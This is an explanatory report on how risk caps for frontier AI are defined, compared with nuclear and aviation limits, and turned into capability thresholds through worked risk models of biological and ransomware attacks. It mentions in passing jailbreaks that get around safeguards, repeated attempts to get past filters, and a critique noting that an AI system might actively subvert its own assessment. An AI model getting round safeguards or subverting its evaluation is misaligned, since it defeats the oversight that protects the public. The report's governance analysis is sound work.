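# Capping the risk of advanced AI systems: how limits are set, stepped up and verified

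## What it means to cap the risk of an AI system

A risk cap is a limit set in advance on how much danger an AI system may pose, together with the response that follows when the system comes near that limit. Aviation and nuclear regulators have set such limits for decades. In AI, the idea applies mostly to the most capable general-purpose models and to a few severe harms: help with biological or chemical weapons, large-scale cyberattacks, and loss of human control over the system. Researchers and companies use the terms risk thresholds, risk tolerances and safety levels; "risk clamping" is not a settled term.

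Anthropic and OpenAI, two American developers, published the first company policies of this kind in 2023. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Samsung and Zhipu.ai (Infosecurity Magazine, *AI Seoul Summit*). Each company promised to publish the thresholds at which it would consider a risk intolerable. According to a summary by the law firm Freshfields, *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, each also agreed not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it could not keep below those thresholds. At the same summit, 27 nations agreed to develop shared thresholds (UK government, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul Summit*).

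### The parts of a complete cap

Risk combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for estimating AI risk continuously, takes this definition from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and turns it into an expected value over a stated period:

$$R = \sum_{\omega} p(\omega)\, h(\omega)$$

Here ω runs over the possible outcomes, p(ω) is the probability of each within the period, and h(ω) is the harm it would do. The sum can be the same for a possible catastrophe and a smaller, certain harm. For example, a 1 in 10,000 chance of 10,000 deaths and the certainty of a single death both come to one expected death. A cap meant to rule out the first but tolerate the second has to set a severity threshold separately and limit the probability of reaching it.

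*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) recommends roughly that form. The limit is less than a given chance per year of a given amount of economic damage or, where nobody can put a figure on the damage, a maximum chance of a described event. The paper's example allows no more than a 10% chance per year that a large language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. This specifies a harm, a probability and a period, but an inspector still could not enforce it. "Damage" covers both a substation that fails for an hour and a national grid that fails for a month. The limit might apply to one model, to everything one developer has released, or to all the language models in the world. It also doesn't yet specify what happens if the limit is broken.

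A complete cap has five parts: the harm, the maximum acceptable probability, the period, the scope and the response. Company policies most often omit the probability. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the published policies of twelve developers and found none that expressed its tolerance as severity combined with probability. OpenAI and xAI each set a threshold for severity but did not give the probability they would accept. OpenAI's threshold was thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. xAI's was more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage.

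The period and scope of a cap can change the risk it allows by orders of magnitude, even if the number stays the same. A chance of 1 in 10,000 per year adds up to about 1 in 1,000 over a decade. If twenty developers each run a risk of 1 in 10,000 per year, and the risks are independent, the public faces a risk of about 1 in 500 per year. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) therefore ask for a material, temporal and territorial scope. Campos and colleagues treat the tolerance as the total risk that society accepts from AI systems. But as Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) point out in *Risk Tiers*, most discussion concerns the procedures of individual companies, although society bears their combined risk. A limit on the total requires a rule for dividing it among developers, who have so far set their limits individually.

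Scope also has to cover the conditions of use. *CENTRY* says that a model's risk changes with data, computing resources and deployment. A model offered as a free download carries a different risk from the same model behind a monitored interface.

A cap differs from a forecast because it includes a response set in advance. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes the usual form, in which certain protections must be in place if a model has a certain capability. In Caputo and colleagues' scheme, the responses range from content filters to a halt in development. Setting them beforehand matters because the decision otherwise falls to people who have a finished product and face a competitor about to ship.

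### Risk, capability and computing power

A developer or regulator can limit the risk itself, what the model can do, or the computing power used to train it.

A limit on risk is closest to what people care about but hardest to check. Aviation regulators can work from long records of failures per flight hour. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives three reasons why risk thresholds remain difficult to use for advanced AI: there is little historical data, failures may take forms nobody has seen, and whether a model causes harm depends partly on people and institutions whose behaviour is hard to predict. Such uncertain estimates are also easy to skew. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) warns that companies may underestimate risks, deliberately or not, to stay below a risk threshold.

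A capability threshold marks a level of ability at which stronger safeguards become necessary, such as the ability to give clear instructions for making a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen. Developers can test for this before release, and the Frontier Model Forum reports that company frameworks use capability thresholds more than any other kind. But whether the instructions lead to an attack depends on who asks, what skills and materials they have, and what defenders do. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, object that capability thresholds often leave out these factors, so developers struggle to justify why a given ability calls for a given safeguard. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) adds that company thresholds often don't specify whether the attacker using the model is a novice or an expert, which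 in cyberattacks can determine whether the model crosses the threshold.

Compute thresholds apply to the amount of computation used in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) lists three advantages: there are fairly authoritative ways to measure compute, a developer can estimate the figure before building the model, and the data centre's operator may be able to confirm it. The same report advises against using compute thresholds alone. Training methods improve, so the same number of FLOP produces a more capable model over time. A model for one kind of data may also need far more computation than a model for another, and training compute does not measure how widely people use the model. The Frontier Model Forum notes that a threshold can miss a small model with a dangerous ability and can lead evaluators to spend time on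 large models that turn out to be harmless.

Koessler and colleagues propose using compute as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look, and capability thresholds to make decisions about safeguards and release. The developer first sets a risk threshold, uses it to help decide where to put the capability thresholds, and then relies mainly on those. If risk estimates become more reliable, Koessler and colleagues would let them influence decisions more directly.

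*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) argues that compute should trigger the gravest decision, whether to pause development, and that capability tests should only help adjust the threshold over time, because they miss dangers nobody thought to test for. The tests do have this weakness, but if they guide the choice of a FLOP threshold, a danger they miss will distort that threshold as well. The advantage of a compute threshold is that a regulator can act on it before the model exists.

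### Risk before and after safeguards

Safety engineers distinguish the risk a system would pose without safeguards from residual risk, which remains once the safeguards are in place. Ziosi and colleagues call the first by its standard name, inherent risk. The kind of cap the Seoul signatories promised applies to residual risk. If R₀ is the inherent risk and the safeguards remove a fraction s of it, the residual risk is R₀(1 − s). To stay within a cap c, the safeguards must remove at least a fraction 1 − c/R₀ of the inherent risk.

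As models become more capable, they may need stronger safeguards to stay within the same cap. Suppose the cap for some catastrophe is 1 in 10,000 per year. If a first model would pose a risk of 1 in 1,000 per year without safeguards, its safeguards must remove 90% of that risk. If a more capable successor would pose a risk of 1 in 100 per year, its safeguards must remove 99%. Reusing the old safeguards, which remove only 90%, would leave a risk of 1 in 1,000 per year, ten times the cap.

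Raising the required risk reduction from 90% to 99% cuts the share of the risk that safeguards may let through from 10% to 1%. Removing 99% of the risk is not the same as blocking 99% of dangerous requests, because people can try repeatedly. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of getting past a filter, a person who tries 100 times has about a 63% chance of getting through at least once.

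According to Campos and colleagues, fixing any two of risk tolerance, capability threshold and required safeguard strength determines the third. They add that few safeguards exist against the gravest risks. In practice, safeguard strength is therefore largely fixed, but the developer can still vary capability. In the invented case, a developer whose best safeguards remove 95% of the risk could release the first model but would have to hold back the second.

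Company frameworks are still far from making this kind of calculation. Stelling and colleagues found that no developer had set a measurable target for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's restrictions). They also found that no developer had shown in advance that its safeguards would keep residual risk below its stated tolerance.

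### Absolute and marginal risk

Absolute risk is the whole risk a system poses, regardless of what other systems exist. Marginal risk is what the system adds to the risk already posed by other available models and tools. The choice between them matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. An open-weight model adds very little risk if it only offers what people can already get cheaply elsewhere. For this reason, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) proposes lighter checks for releases well below the frontier. The same paper acknowledges that most evaluations do not systematically compare models against a baseline of existing models and tools, and that a comparison made on release day does not establish how much harm the model could do later.

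Calculating marginal risk requires an estimate of what would happen without the system. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses historical frequencies, incident reports and expert judgement to estimate how often a given attack would succeed without language models. It then estimates the same scenario with them and subtracts the first estimate from the second. This works tolerably well for cybercrime, which has a long record. Scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system have no such baseline to subtract, so their marginal risk is in effect their absolute risk.

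The larger problem is that the baseline moves. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers variously compare their models with human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model or a competitor's. In another invented case, a rule forbids any release from adding more than 1 in 10,000 per year to the risk from the models already available. Ten releases that each add just under that amount would all pass, but together they would raise the annual risk by nearly 1 in 1,000. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* identifies this problem in most company frameworks, where comparison with earlier AI systems can make growing danger look like ordinary progress.

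Competition can loosen the limit further. In the policies that Stelling and colleagues read in 2025, both OpenAI and Anthropic included clauses letting them judge their safeguards partly by what competitors do. Anthropic reasoned that if another developer had already released a dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards, its own contribution to the risk would be small, so it might lower its requirements. If every company follows this reasoning, the least careful developer sets the standard for all, even though the logic is hard to fault for one company deciding about one model.

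Marginal risk is the right measure for judging whether holding back a particular model would help, but a poor one for telling the public how much danger it faces. A fixed baseline, such as what a person could do without AI in a named year, removes most of the drift. IAPS's *Responsible Scaling*, an early think tank critique of company policies, called for limits on the absolute amount of risk above a baseline instead of a ratio to it. A doubling can take a risk from one in a billion to two in a billion, or from one in ten to two in ten.

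### The working cycle

Keeping a system under a cap is a loop of five steps: set the limit, estimate the risk, compare the estimate with the limit, respond, and verify that the response worked. Koessler and colleagues describe the middle three. Other industries follow much the same sequence. Campos and colleagues cite a review of practice that found most of them use planning, identification, analysis, treatment and monitoring.

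Different people should probably do different steps. The developer knows the model best and is well placed to estimate its risk, but it also has the most to gain from a low estimate. Caputo and colleagues would leave it to governments and public deliberation to decide how much risk is acceptable, and they want outside auditors to check the companies' work. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* also recommends thresholds that outsiders can verify and governments can enforce.

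The developer repeats this loop several times for a single model. In the procedure of Caputo and colleagues, the developer first forecasts the model's abilities from the planned computing power, data and design, because some protections, such as those against theft of the model, must be ready when training begins. The developer then tests the model at intervals during training, when the main training run ends, and again after adding safeguards. Assessment continues after release, because a model that met its cap on release day can later exceed it even if the model hasn't changed. Someone may discover a new jailbreak, a skilled criminal group may take an interest, or better software built around the model may increase what it can do.

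## How an acceptable level of risk is chosen

### Limits in aviation and nuclear power

Some regulators state the acceptable level of risk as a number. The US Federal Aviation Administration asks that failures which would prevent continued safe flight and landing occur no more than once per billion flight-hours. At that rate, a fleet flying ten million hours a year would have one such failure per century. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation uses two thresholds for the yearly risk that a plant kills a member of the public. The risk is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Koessler and colleagues collected these figures when they looked for precedents for AI.

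A limit can also apply to an event that comes before any deaths. *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, Behrens and Özcan's comparison of four safety-critical industries, reports that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires operators to keep the risk of core damage below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year and the risk of a large radioactive release below 1 in a million. Engineers can estimate the chance of core damage more easily than the chance of deaths, but someone then has to decide how much core damage matters. The same trade-off arises in AI when choosing between a limit on deaths from a biological attack and a limit on the chance that someone acquires a biological weapon.

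If a risk falls between the two British limits, the operator must make it "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). It has to keep adding safety measures until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit. Suppose a plant exposes 1,000 neighbours to a risk of 1 in 100,000 per year each, and a new valve would halve that risk for 40 years. The valve would prevent an expected 0.2 deaths. If the regulator values a life at £2 million, the benefit is £400,000. The operator would probably have to install the valve if it cost £500,000, because that exceeds the benefit but not grossly. It could refuse if the valve cost £50 million.

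In British practice this argument matters more than the numbers. Behrens and Özcan describe a system in which each operator submits a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, and the regulator judges each plant individually. Critics say ALARP is vague, encourages excessive caution and stifles innovation. Its main attraction is that operators must keep looking for improvements after they have met the upper limit.

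### Many deaths at once

A limit on individual risk does not distinguish between scattered accidents and a single catastrophe. Applied to everyone on Earth, a limit of 1 in a million per year would permit either about 8,000 separate deaths a year or a 1 in a million chance each year of killing all eight billion people. Many regulators therefore also limit societal risk, the risk that one event kills a group of people.

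They often draw this limit on an F/N diagram, which plots the number of deaths, N, along the horizontal axis and the yearly frequency of events that bad, F, up the vertical axis. The limit is a line that slopes downward, and an activity fails if its own curve rises above the line anywhere. The slope expresses how much the regulator dislikes large accidents. If the permitted frequency falls tenfold whenever the number of deaths rises tenfold, the expected number of deaths stays the same along the whole line. The Dutch nuclear regulator uses a steeper line:

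$$F(10N) \le \frac{10^{-5}}{N^2}$$

This permits an accident with 10 deaths once in 100,000 years, one with 100 deaths once in 10 million years, and one with 1,000 deaths once in a billion years. Each tenfold rise in deaths cuts the permitted frequency a hundredfold, so the regulator tolerates far fewer expected deaths from large accidents than from small ones.

Regulators disagree widely about how much risk is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly frequency of an event with 1,000 deaths ranged from 1 in a million, in British rules on transporting dangerous substances, to 1 in 100 billion, in Swiss rules on fixed installations and tunnels. Limits on individual risk are much more uniform. Many regulators use 1 in a million per year, though perhaps only because they copied one another. Few seem to have worked out their figure from costs and benefits.

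### Whether the numbers carry over to AI

An AI developer adopting the aviation figure would first need a unit of exposure. Flight-hours work because the danger grows roughly in proportion to them. For a service with a billion conversations a day, a limit of one catastrophe per billion conversations would allow an average of one catastrophe a day. A yearly limit avoids this problem but can miss harms that develop slowly. Koessler and colleagues note that a biological weapon may take several years to develop, so a 12-month limit could miss an attack that began with a model's help.

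A second difficulty is the size of the worst case. Extending the Dutch line to an event that killed eight billion people would permit a yearly probability of about 1.6 × 10⁻²³. The Dutch regulator never meant the line for such events, and no developer could show that a system met that figure. Stopping the line at some maximum number of deaths would make the limit usable, but would treat extinction as no worse than the largest accident on the chart. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, a critique from MIRI, a research institute that has long warned of extinction from AI, argues that developers' frameworks fall short of basic practice in fields whose worst accidents are far smaller and where the system under assessment cannot actively subvert the assessment.

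AI lacks an accident record and has an open-ended list of uses. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute and the OECD discussed both problems with people from the nuclear and aviation industries at the AI Action Summit in Paris. The OECD's *Insights from the AI Action Summit* reports that some participants doubted that anyone could set comparable thresholds for AI, while others replied that nuclear power was also new when regulators began to discuss its limits. The reply is partly convincing. No one has observed a reactor for 10,000 years, so nuclear engineers calculate the likelihood of rare failures from the failure rates of parts such as pumps and valves. The comparison is weaker for AI because there is not yet an agreed list of parts or failure rates for them.

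The objection that AI is general-purpose is easier to answer. Critics compare AI models to electricity and say that a supplier cannot foresee, or be responsible for, everything people do with its product. Koessler and colleagues agree, but say a regulator can specify which effects count. For example, it might count deaths from an attack that a model helped to plan, but not harm to workers displaced by AI. They think a risk threshold is easiest to justify where a single event could do great harm and the developer supplies users directly.

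The form of these limits therefore carries over to AI better than the numbers do. That form combines an upper bound, a duty to improve below it, and a stricter standard for larger disasters. IAPS nevertheless recommended in its critique of Anthropic's original policy that AI companies base their thresholds on other industries' tolerances for societal risk, and expected this to produce lower limits than Anthropic's. A company would then at least have to explain why the public should accept more risk from its models than from a chemical plant.

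### The choices behind a number

Regulators have set numerical risk limits by looking at the risks people already accept, such as those of driving, by copying the limit of a comparable industry, or by weighing costs against benefits. All three methods involve value judgements. Using driving as a benchmark for AI, for example, requires deciding how much it matters that drivers choose to drive and get most of the benefit, while a person who dies in an engineered pandemic may never have used the model that helped to cause it.

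Weighing harms against benefits requires a common measure. When US nuclear regulators set their safety goals in 1983, they compared nuclear power with coal, the competing way to generate electricity. Maritime regulators calculated how much benefit aviation produces for each death, using company revenue as the measure of benefit, and applied the ratio to shipping. The same calculation would work badly for AI. Koessler and colleagues point out that revenue may leave out benefits such as fundamental scientific advances. It also leaves out losses to people who are not customers, so it could understate or overstate the net benefit.

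A regulator can set a looser limit where safeguards are expensive, or it can ignore cost when setting the upper limit and consider it only in the ALARP band below. Under the second approach, a company whose model exceeds the upper limit cannot justify this by arguing that a fix would cost too much. Besides expense, the relevant drawbacks of AI safeguards include delayed products and refused requests from legitimate users, such as biologists whose questions resemble an attacker's.

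When a risk estimate is uncertain, guarding against the release of a dangerous model makes it more likely that a safe one is held back. Suppose the limit is 1 in 10,000 per year and the developer's best estimate is 1 in 20,000, but the true figure could be ten times higher. The model passes if the developer uses the best estimate, but at the upper end of the range its risk is five times the limit. A cap should therefore specify which figure to use, since that choice can matter as much as the limit itself. Koessler and colleagues favour a larger margin where the harm is more severe and harder to reverse.

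Minimising expected harm is only one ethical standard. US rules for some oil and gas facilities set stricter limits near schools, hospitals and prisons, whose occupants are especially vulnerable. Other rules make a risk acceptable only if the people exposed to it have consented. Both standards are hard to apply to an AI model used worldwide, because nearly everyone is exposed to the risk and has not been asked to consent.

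In the four industries that Behrens and Özcan studied, government agencies commonly decide what risk is acceptable and companies must prove that they meet the standard. AI companies mostly do both jobs themselves. Even the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which accompanies its AI Act, lets them choose the level. Companies that sign the code promise to establish "clear and measurable thresholds" for each systemic risk and to justify them, according to the text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025). Koessler and colleagues argue that regulators have more legitimacy and better incentives than companies to choose the level, because the harm would fall mostly on people outside the company. But governments may act late. Behrens and Özcan give the example of US safety rules for federal dams, which Congress passed in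 1978 after several major failures, including that of the Teton Dam two years earlier.

### Arguments for and against a numerical cap

The main argument for a numerical risk cap is that it is set in terms of the harm itself. Capability thresholds for cyberattacks and for biological weapons may correspond to very different levels of danger without anyone noticing. If a company expresses both risks in expected deaths or dollars, it can see where another million dollars of safeguards would help most. A numerical cap also lets the company choose its safeguards, so a regulator does not have to write today's methods into law.

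Setting the limit before a model is finished keeps a company from deciding afterwards that whatever risk it finds is acceptable. But the company may then be tempted to skew the risk estimate instead, which may be harder to detect. A team can reach a convenient figure through a series of assumptions that are each defensible. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates, or that companies give each assessor only one stage of a scenario, so that no one can easily control the overall estimate. Both remedies require expertise that few regulators have.

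They want risk thresholds to inform decisions without determining them as long as the estimates remain unreliable. Exceeding a threshold might trigger further tests, or a notice to the board or to a regulator with the power to veto the release. This is sensible, but it gives up some of a limit's protection against motivated reasoning, because a company that may exceed its limit after further thought can do the motivated reasoning at that stage. A veto held by someone outside the company would prevent this better than another round of internal review.

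Participants at the Paris meeting warned that a precise probability may look like a technical finding when it is partly a decision about whose safety counts and how much. This is a reason to publish the reasoning along with the figure. A company that releases a model without stating a limit has also made that decision, but has disclosed less about it.

### What experts said in 2024

The largest study of specialists' views is the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, which researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), the OECD and Oxford published in August 2025. In September and October 2024 they invited 379 people: 268 members of the OECD's network of AI experts and 111 AI researchers from outside it. The 166 who took part rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

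| Statement | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| There should be a threshold above which risk is unacceptable | 1.25 |
| Different harms should have different risk thresholds | 1.22 |
| Panels of stakeholders should set thresholds | 1.08 |
| There should be a threshold below which risk is broadly acceptable | 0.91 |
| Between these two, companies should add safeguards unless the cost is grossly disproportionate | 0.90 |
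| Thresholds should be numbers or numerical ranges | 0.62 |
| Exceeding a risk threshold should trigger a strict decision rule | 0.00 |
| Governments alone should set thresholds | −0.42 |
| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

The respondents broadly endorsed the British two-limit scheme but did not support making it binding. They were also lukewarm about making thresholds quantitative, with nearly a third neither agreeing nor disagreeing. This seems to be because they distrust the estimates. They agreed that companies may downplay risks to stay under a threshold (1.44) and that reliable ways to estimate risk are lacking (1.23).

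Respondents gave fairly weak and almost equal support to justifying a risk level by expert opinion (0.63), limits from other industries (0.61) or cost-benefit analysis (0.59). They were neutral about inferring a limit from the risks people accept in daily life (−0.02). They also agreed that the peculiarities of AI limit how far thresholds from other industries apply (0.82), so many evidently saw those thresholds as a useful but imperfect guide.

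Respondents who worked in private companies were neutral on whether capability thresholds should be based on risk thresholds (−0.08), while everyone else mildly agreed (0.70). Only about a fifth of those who gave their sector worked in private companies, so the gap comes from a small group.

The survey is better evidence of which ideas policy specialists supported than of what the acceptable level of risk should be. The researchers did not ask participants for a number. They also did not ask directly whether thresholds were a good idea, and they acknowledge that the questionnaire may have implied that they were. Participation fell from about 160 people on the first questions to just over 110 on the last. In a parallel public consultation with 45 participants, one person objected that "no one knows or can agree on how to determine the probability."

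### How bad is catastrophic?

Limiting the probability of a catastrophe requires defining one. OpenAI sets its threshold at thousands of deaths or grave injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, far above the thresholds lawmakers have chosen. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable AI models, defines a catastrophic risk in terms of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, set the threshold at 100 or more deaths or serious injuries or at least $1 billion in damages, though the state has since amended the act.

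Because of this gap, a cap on the probability of catastrophe would be a much weaker promise under OpenAI's definition than the same cap under California's. On the Dutch nuclear line, for example, an event with 5,000 deaths has to be 10,000 times rarer than one with 50. The definitions also serve different purposes. The two state laws use theirs mainly to decide which risks developers must plan for and report, and neither sets a maximum probability.

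Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives no general figure. It uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe harms, such as existential threats or the fundamental destabilisation of global systems, and leaves statutory definitions to separate compliance documents. It is more specific about new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, where it refers to events comparable to COVID-19 or worse. The broad wording lets the company consider harms that cannot be counted in deaths or dollars, such as a seizure of political power, but makes it hard for an outsider to show that the company has misjudged a case.

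### The dispute over absolute and marginal risk

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy committed it to reduce the absolute risk from its models to an acceptable level, whatever other developers did. A rewrite of the policy then dropped this commitment. The company attributes the change to a collective action problem. Public safety depends on what all developers do, so if one stops to build safeguards while the others continue, the least careful developers set the pace of development, and the one that stopped can no longer do safety research on the most capable models. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for.

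The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and the company says it cannot commit to following the recommendations alone. It still promises to report the absolute risk that remains after safeguards, and to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks even if its own contribution is small. If it relies heavily on marginal risk to justify going ahead, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the risk report. The report must also compare Anthropic with its competitors and describe what it has done to encourage regulation.

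In its September 2025 framework, Google DeepMind, like Anthropic, allows marginal risk relative to competitors to count in a decision to deploy. Stelling and colleagues lowered the framework's score for defining a risk tolerance as a result. A practical argument for this approach is that marginal risk is generally easier to measure than absolute risk, as GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief on company frameworks, observes. Comparing two models in the same test requires fewer assumptions than estimating how many attacks will occur worldwide.

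The same brief contains the most direct reply to Anthropic's reasoning. A company may misjudge its competitors' safeguards and relax its own in the mistaken belief that this adds no risk. Even if it judges them correctly, some harms grow with the number of users. If two companies each serve a million people and one company's model gives unsafe medical advice, the other exposes another million people by lowering its standard. The argument that a competitor has already done the damage works best for harms that require only one unsafe model, such as an attack for which one source of instructions is enough.

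GovAI also warns that risk can drift upward through many small increases. A percentage limit makes the drift accelerate, because each increase enlarges the next. If each release may raise the prevailing risk by up to 10%, 25 releases could make it nearly eleven times as high. A similar drift can occur under the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which would adjust safeguards to how capable an open-weight release is relative to the best closed models. As closed models improve, an open model that trails them by the same gap becomes more capable.

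The LessWrong post *marginal risk is bs* makes a simpler objection. There are only three to ten frontier developers, so by a naive calculation each one's share of the risk is three to ten times smaller than the total. If the total were 10%, even a tenth of it would be 1%, which is 10,000 times the 1 in a million that many regulators use for individual risk. This calculation assumes that the risk divides among the companies. Anthropic's case depends on the opposite assumption, that others would create much of the danger if it withdrew, which could make its marginal contribution very small. Which assumption is more accurate depends on the harm, and probably on how far ahead the company is, since a developer with a long lead can hardly claim that its competitors would pose the same risk anyway.

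Part of the disagreement is about which baseline to use when measuring the risk a model adds. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* distinguishes a world without modern AI, such as one with only the technology of 2023, from a world that includes the most dangerous models already available. Anthropic uses both. Its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons compares a model's help with what a team could do using the best models of 2023, so competitors' progress does not change whether a model crosses it. But when Anthropic decides whether to go ahead with a model that has crossed the threshold, it can take today's competitors into account.

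Anthropic's reporting rules make this second step visible but don't cap it. If every developer followed the same policy, each could honestly report high and rising risk and continue. The old commitment would not have capped total risk either, because it bound only one company. Anthropic concludes in its policy that its recommendations would work best if third parties governed all the relevant developers. Such a body could set an absolute limit on risk for the industry and use marginal risk to decide how much of that limit each model may take up.

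## From a risk limit to a capability threshold

A developer has to find out whether its AI stays within the risk limit, whoever sets that limit. Nobody can directly measure an AI's chance of contributing to a catastrophe, but evaluators can test whether it solves a hacking puzzle or spots a mistake in a laboratory protocol. A risk model connects these test results to the chance of catastrophe. Analysts lay out the steps between a person using the AI and the eventual harm, estimate how likely each step is, and work out how capable the AI can become before the risk exceeds the limit.

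### A worked example

The basic calculation multiplies four quantities:

$$R = N \times A \times P \times D$$

N is the number of groups that attempt a given attack, A is the number of attempts each makes per year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and D is the damage from a success. Analysts estimate all four without AI and again with it, and the difference is the added risk.

In an invented example, a government says that no AI model may add more than 0.1% to the yearly probability of a biological attack that kills over 1,000 people. The limit already specifies the damage, so D drops out and only the probability matters. Suppose two groups a year attempt such an attack, once each. The analysts split an attempt into four stages and estimate what share of the groups that reach each stage complete it.

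| Stage | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Draw up a workable plan | 20% | 40% |
| Obtain the materials | 50% | 50% |
| Produce the agent | 2% | 4% |
| Release it effectively | 50% | 50% |
| All four stages | 0.1% | 0.4% |

The AI doubles the chance of getting through each of two stages, which quadruples the chance of overall success. With two attempts a year, the probability of an attack rises from about 0.2% to about 0.8%, so the AI adds about 0.6% a year. To bring this down to 0.1%, safeguards must remove at least 1 − 0.1/0.6, or about 83%, of the added risk. If the government had instead limited the total risk to 0.1%, no safeguard on the AI could have met the limit, because the risk without AI is already about 0.2%.

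The capability threshold comes from running the calculation backwards. If two attempts may together add 0.1 percentage points of risk, the success rate of each may rise by 0.05 points, from 0.1% to 0.15%. The AI therefore needs safeguards once it makes success one and a half times as likely. If it helps equally with planning and production, it reaches that point when it raises the success rate of planning from 20% to about 24.5% and that of production from 2% to about 2.45%. An experiment would need many thousands of participants to detect the change in production, so evaluators have to rely on indirect evidence, such as test scores, and someone has to judge which score corresponds to a gain of that size.

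AI may also change how many people try. If it encouraged a third group to attempt an attack each year, the yearly probability would reach about 1.2%. AI would then have added 1 percentage point, and safeguards would have to remove 90% of that increase. A limit on all biological attacks also has to cover every route to one. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, advise stricter limits when analysts have considered fewer scenarios. If the hypothetical attack is one of five equally dangerous routes, it can use only a fifth of the limit, or 0.02%, and the required reduction with two groups rises from 83% to 97%.

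All these figures depend on the estimate that the AI adds 0.6% a year. If the true figure is ten times higher, safeguards must remove 98% of the added risk. If it is ten times lower, the AI adds 0.06% and needs no safeguards. Attempts to build such models for real attacks show that an error of that size is quite possible.

### Estimating the risk without AI

The most detailed public attempt concerns cyberattacks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents risk models for nine scenarios, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Nine of the team's 20 members worked at SaferAI, a research organisation that also developed the general method in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. The team measured harm as expected economic damage per year and divided each attack into stages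 using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of 14 types of attacker objective, such as gaining entry or stealing data.

One scenario is ransomware against companies with roughly 75 to 250 employees. The criminals break in through a software vulnerability, copy the company's data, encrypt its systems and demand payment. To estimate how many groups do this, the researchers started with about 700 "affiliates", the gangs that carry out attacks with ransomware supplied by someone else. They assumed that 200 of these were skilled groups of about ten people, that 40% of those groups attacked companies of this size, that 40% of those attackers both stole and encrypted data, and that 29% of those broke in through vulnerabilities. This gives about ten groups, with a range of one to 40.

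The number of attempts was harder to estimate, because gangs don't publish their failures. The researchers estimated it in three ways: 150 attempts per group per year based on staff time, 350 based on known successes and an assumed success rate of 10%, and 400 based on the number of payouts a gang might need to stay motivated. They settled on 200, with a range from 75 to 500. One published count of 493 million ransomware attempts in 2022 would have implied about 160,000 attempts a year by each criminal, probably because it included every phishing email or automated scan.

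Together, the most likely values imply 2,000 attacks a year by these groups, with a range from 75 if both values are at their low ends to 20,000 if both are at their high ends. Either extreme is unlikely, since both estimates would have to be wrong in the same direction, but the figure is this uncertain even before accounting for AI, the success rate or the damage.

Even the most likely values can mislead, because a limit on expected damage concerns the average. For quantities such as these, Murray and colleagues use a distribution with the mean

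$$\mu = \frac{a + 4m + b}{6}$$

where a is the lowest possible value, m the most likely and b the highest. If, for simplicity, the published ranges are taken as the outer limits, the mean is 13.5 groups making 229 attempts each, or about 3,100 attacks a year. This is half as many again as the most likely values suggest, because both ranges stretch further upward than downward.

Analysts can also start from the total damage and divide it up. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) distributes $500 billion of yearly cybercrime damage across ten kinds of attack. It attributes $80 billion to phishing for passwords, based on 80 million attempts, a 10% success rate and $10,000 of damage per success. The paper offers these figures as illustrations and warns against using them in release decisions. Because there are so many attempts, an AI that raised the success rate from 10% to 10.125% would,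 on these figures, add $1 billion of damage a year, and no practical test would detect so small a change.

Estimates of biological risk rest on much less data. Raman and colleagues mention a study by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, which estimated that accidental releases from laboratories could cause a global pandemic once every 560 to 13,000 years. Other specialists strongly disputed its assumptions. Modelling deliberate attacks also requires guesses about the intentions and skills of people who hide both. The method also works poorly for attacks that nobody has tried. If the number of attempts without AI is zero, multiplying it by an uplift still gives zero, so analysts have to guess the number of attempts with AI directly.

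### Estimating what AI adds

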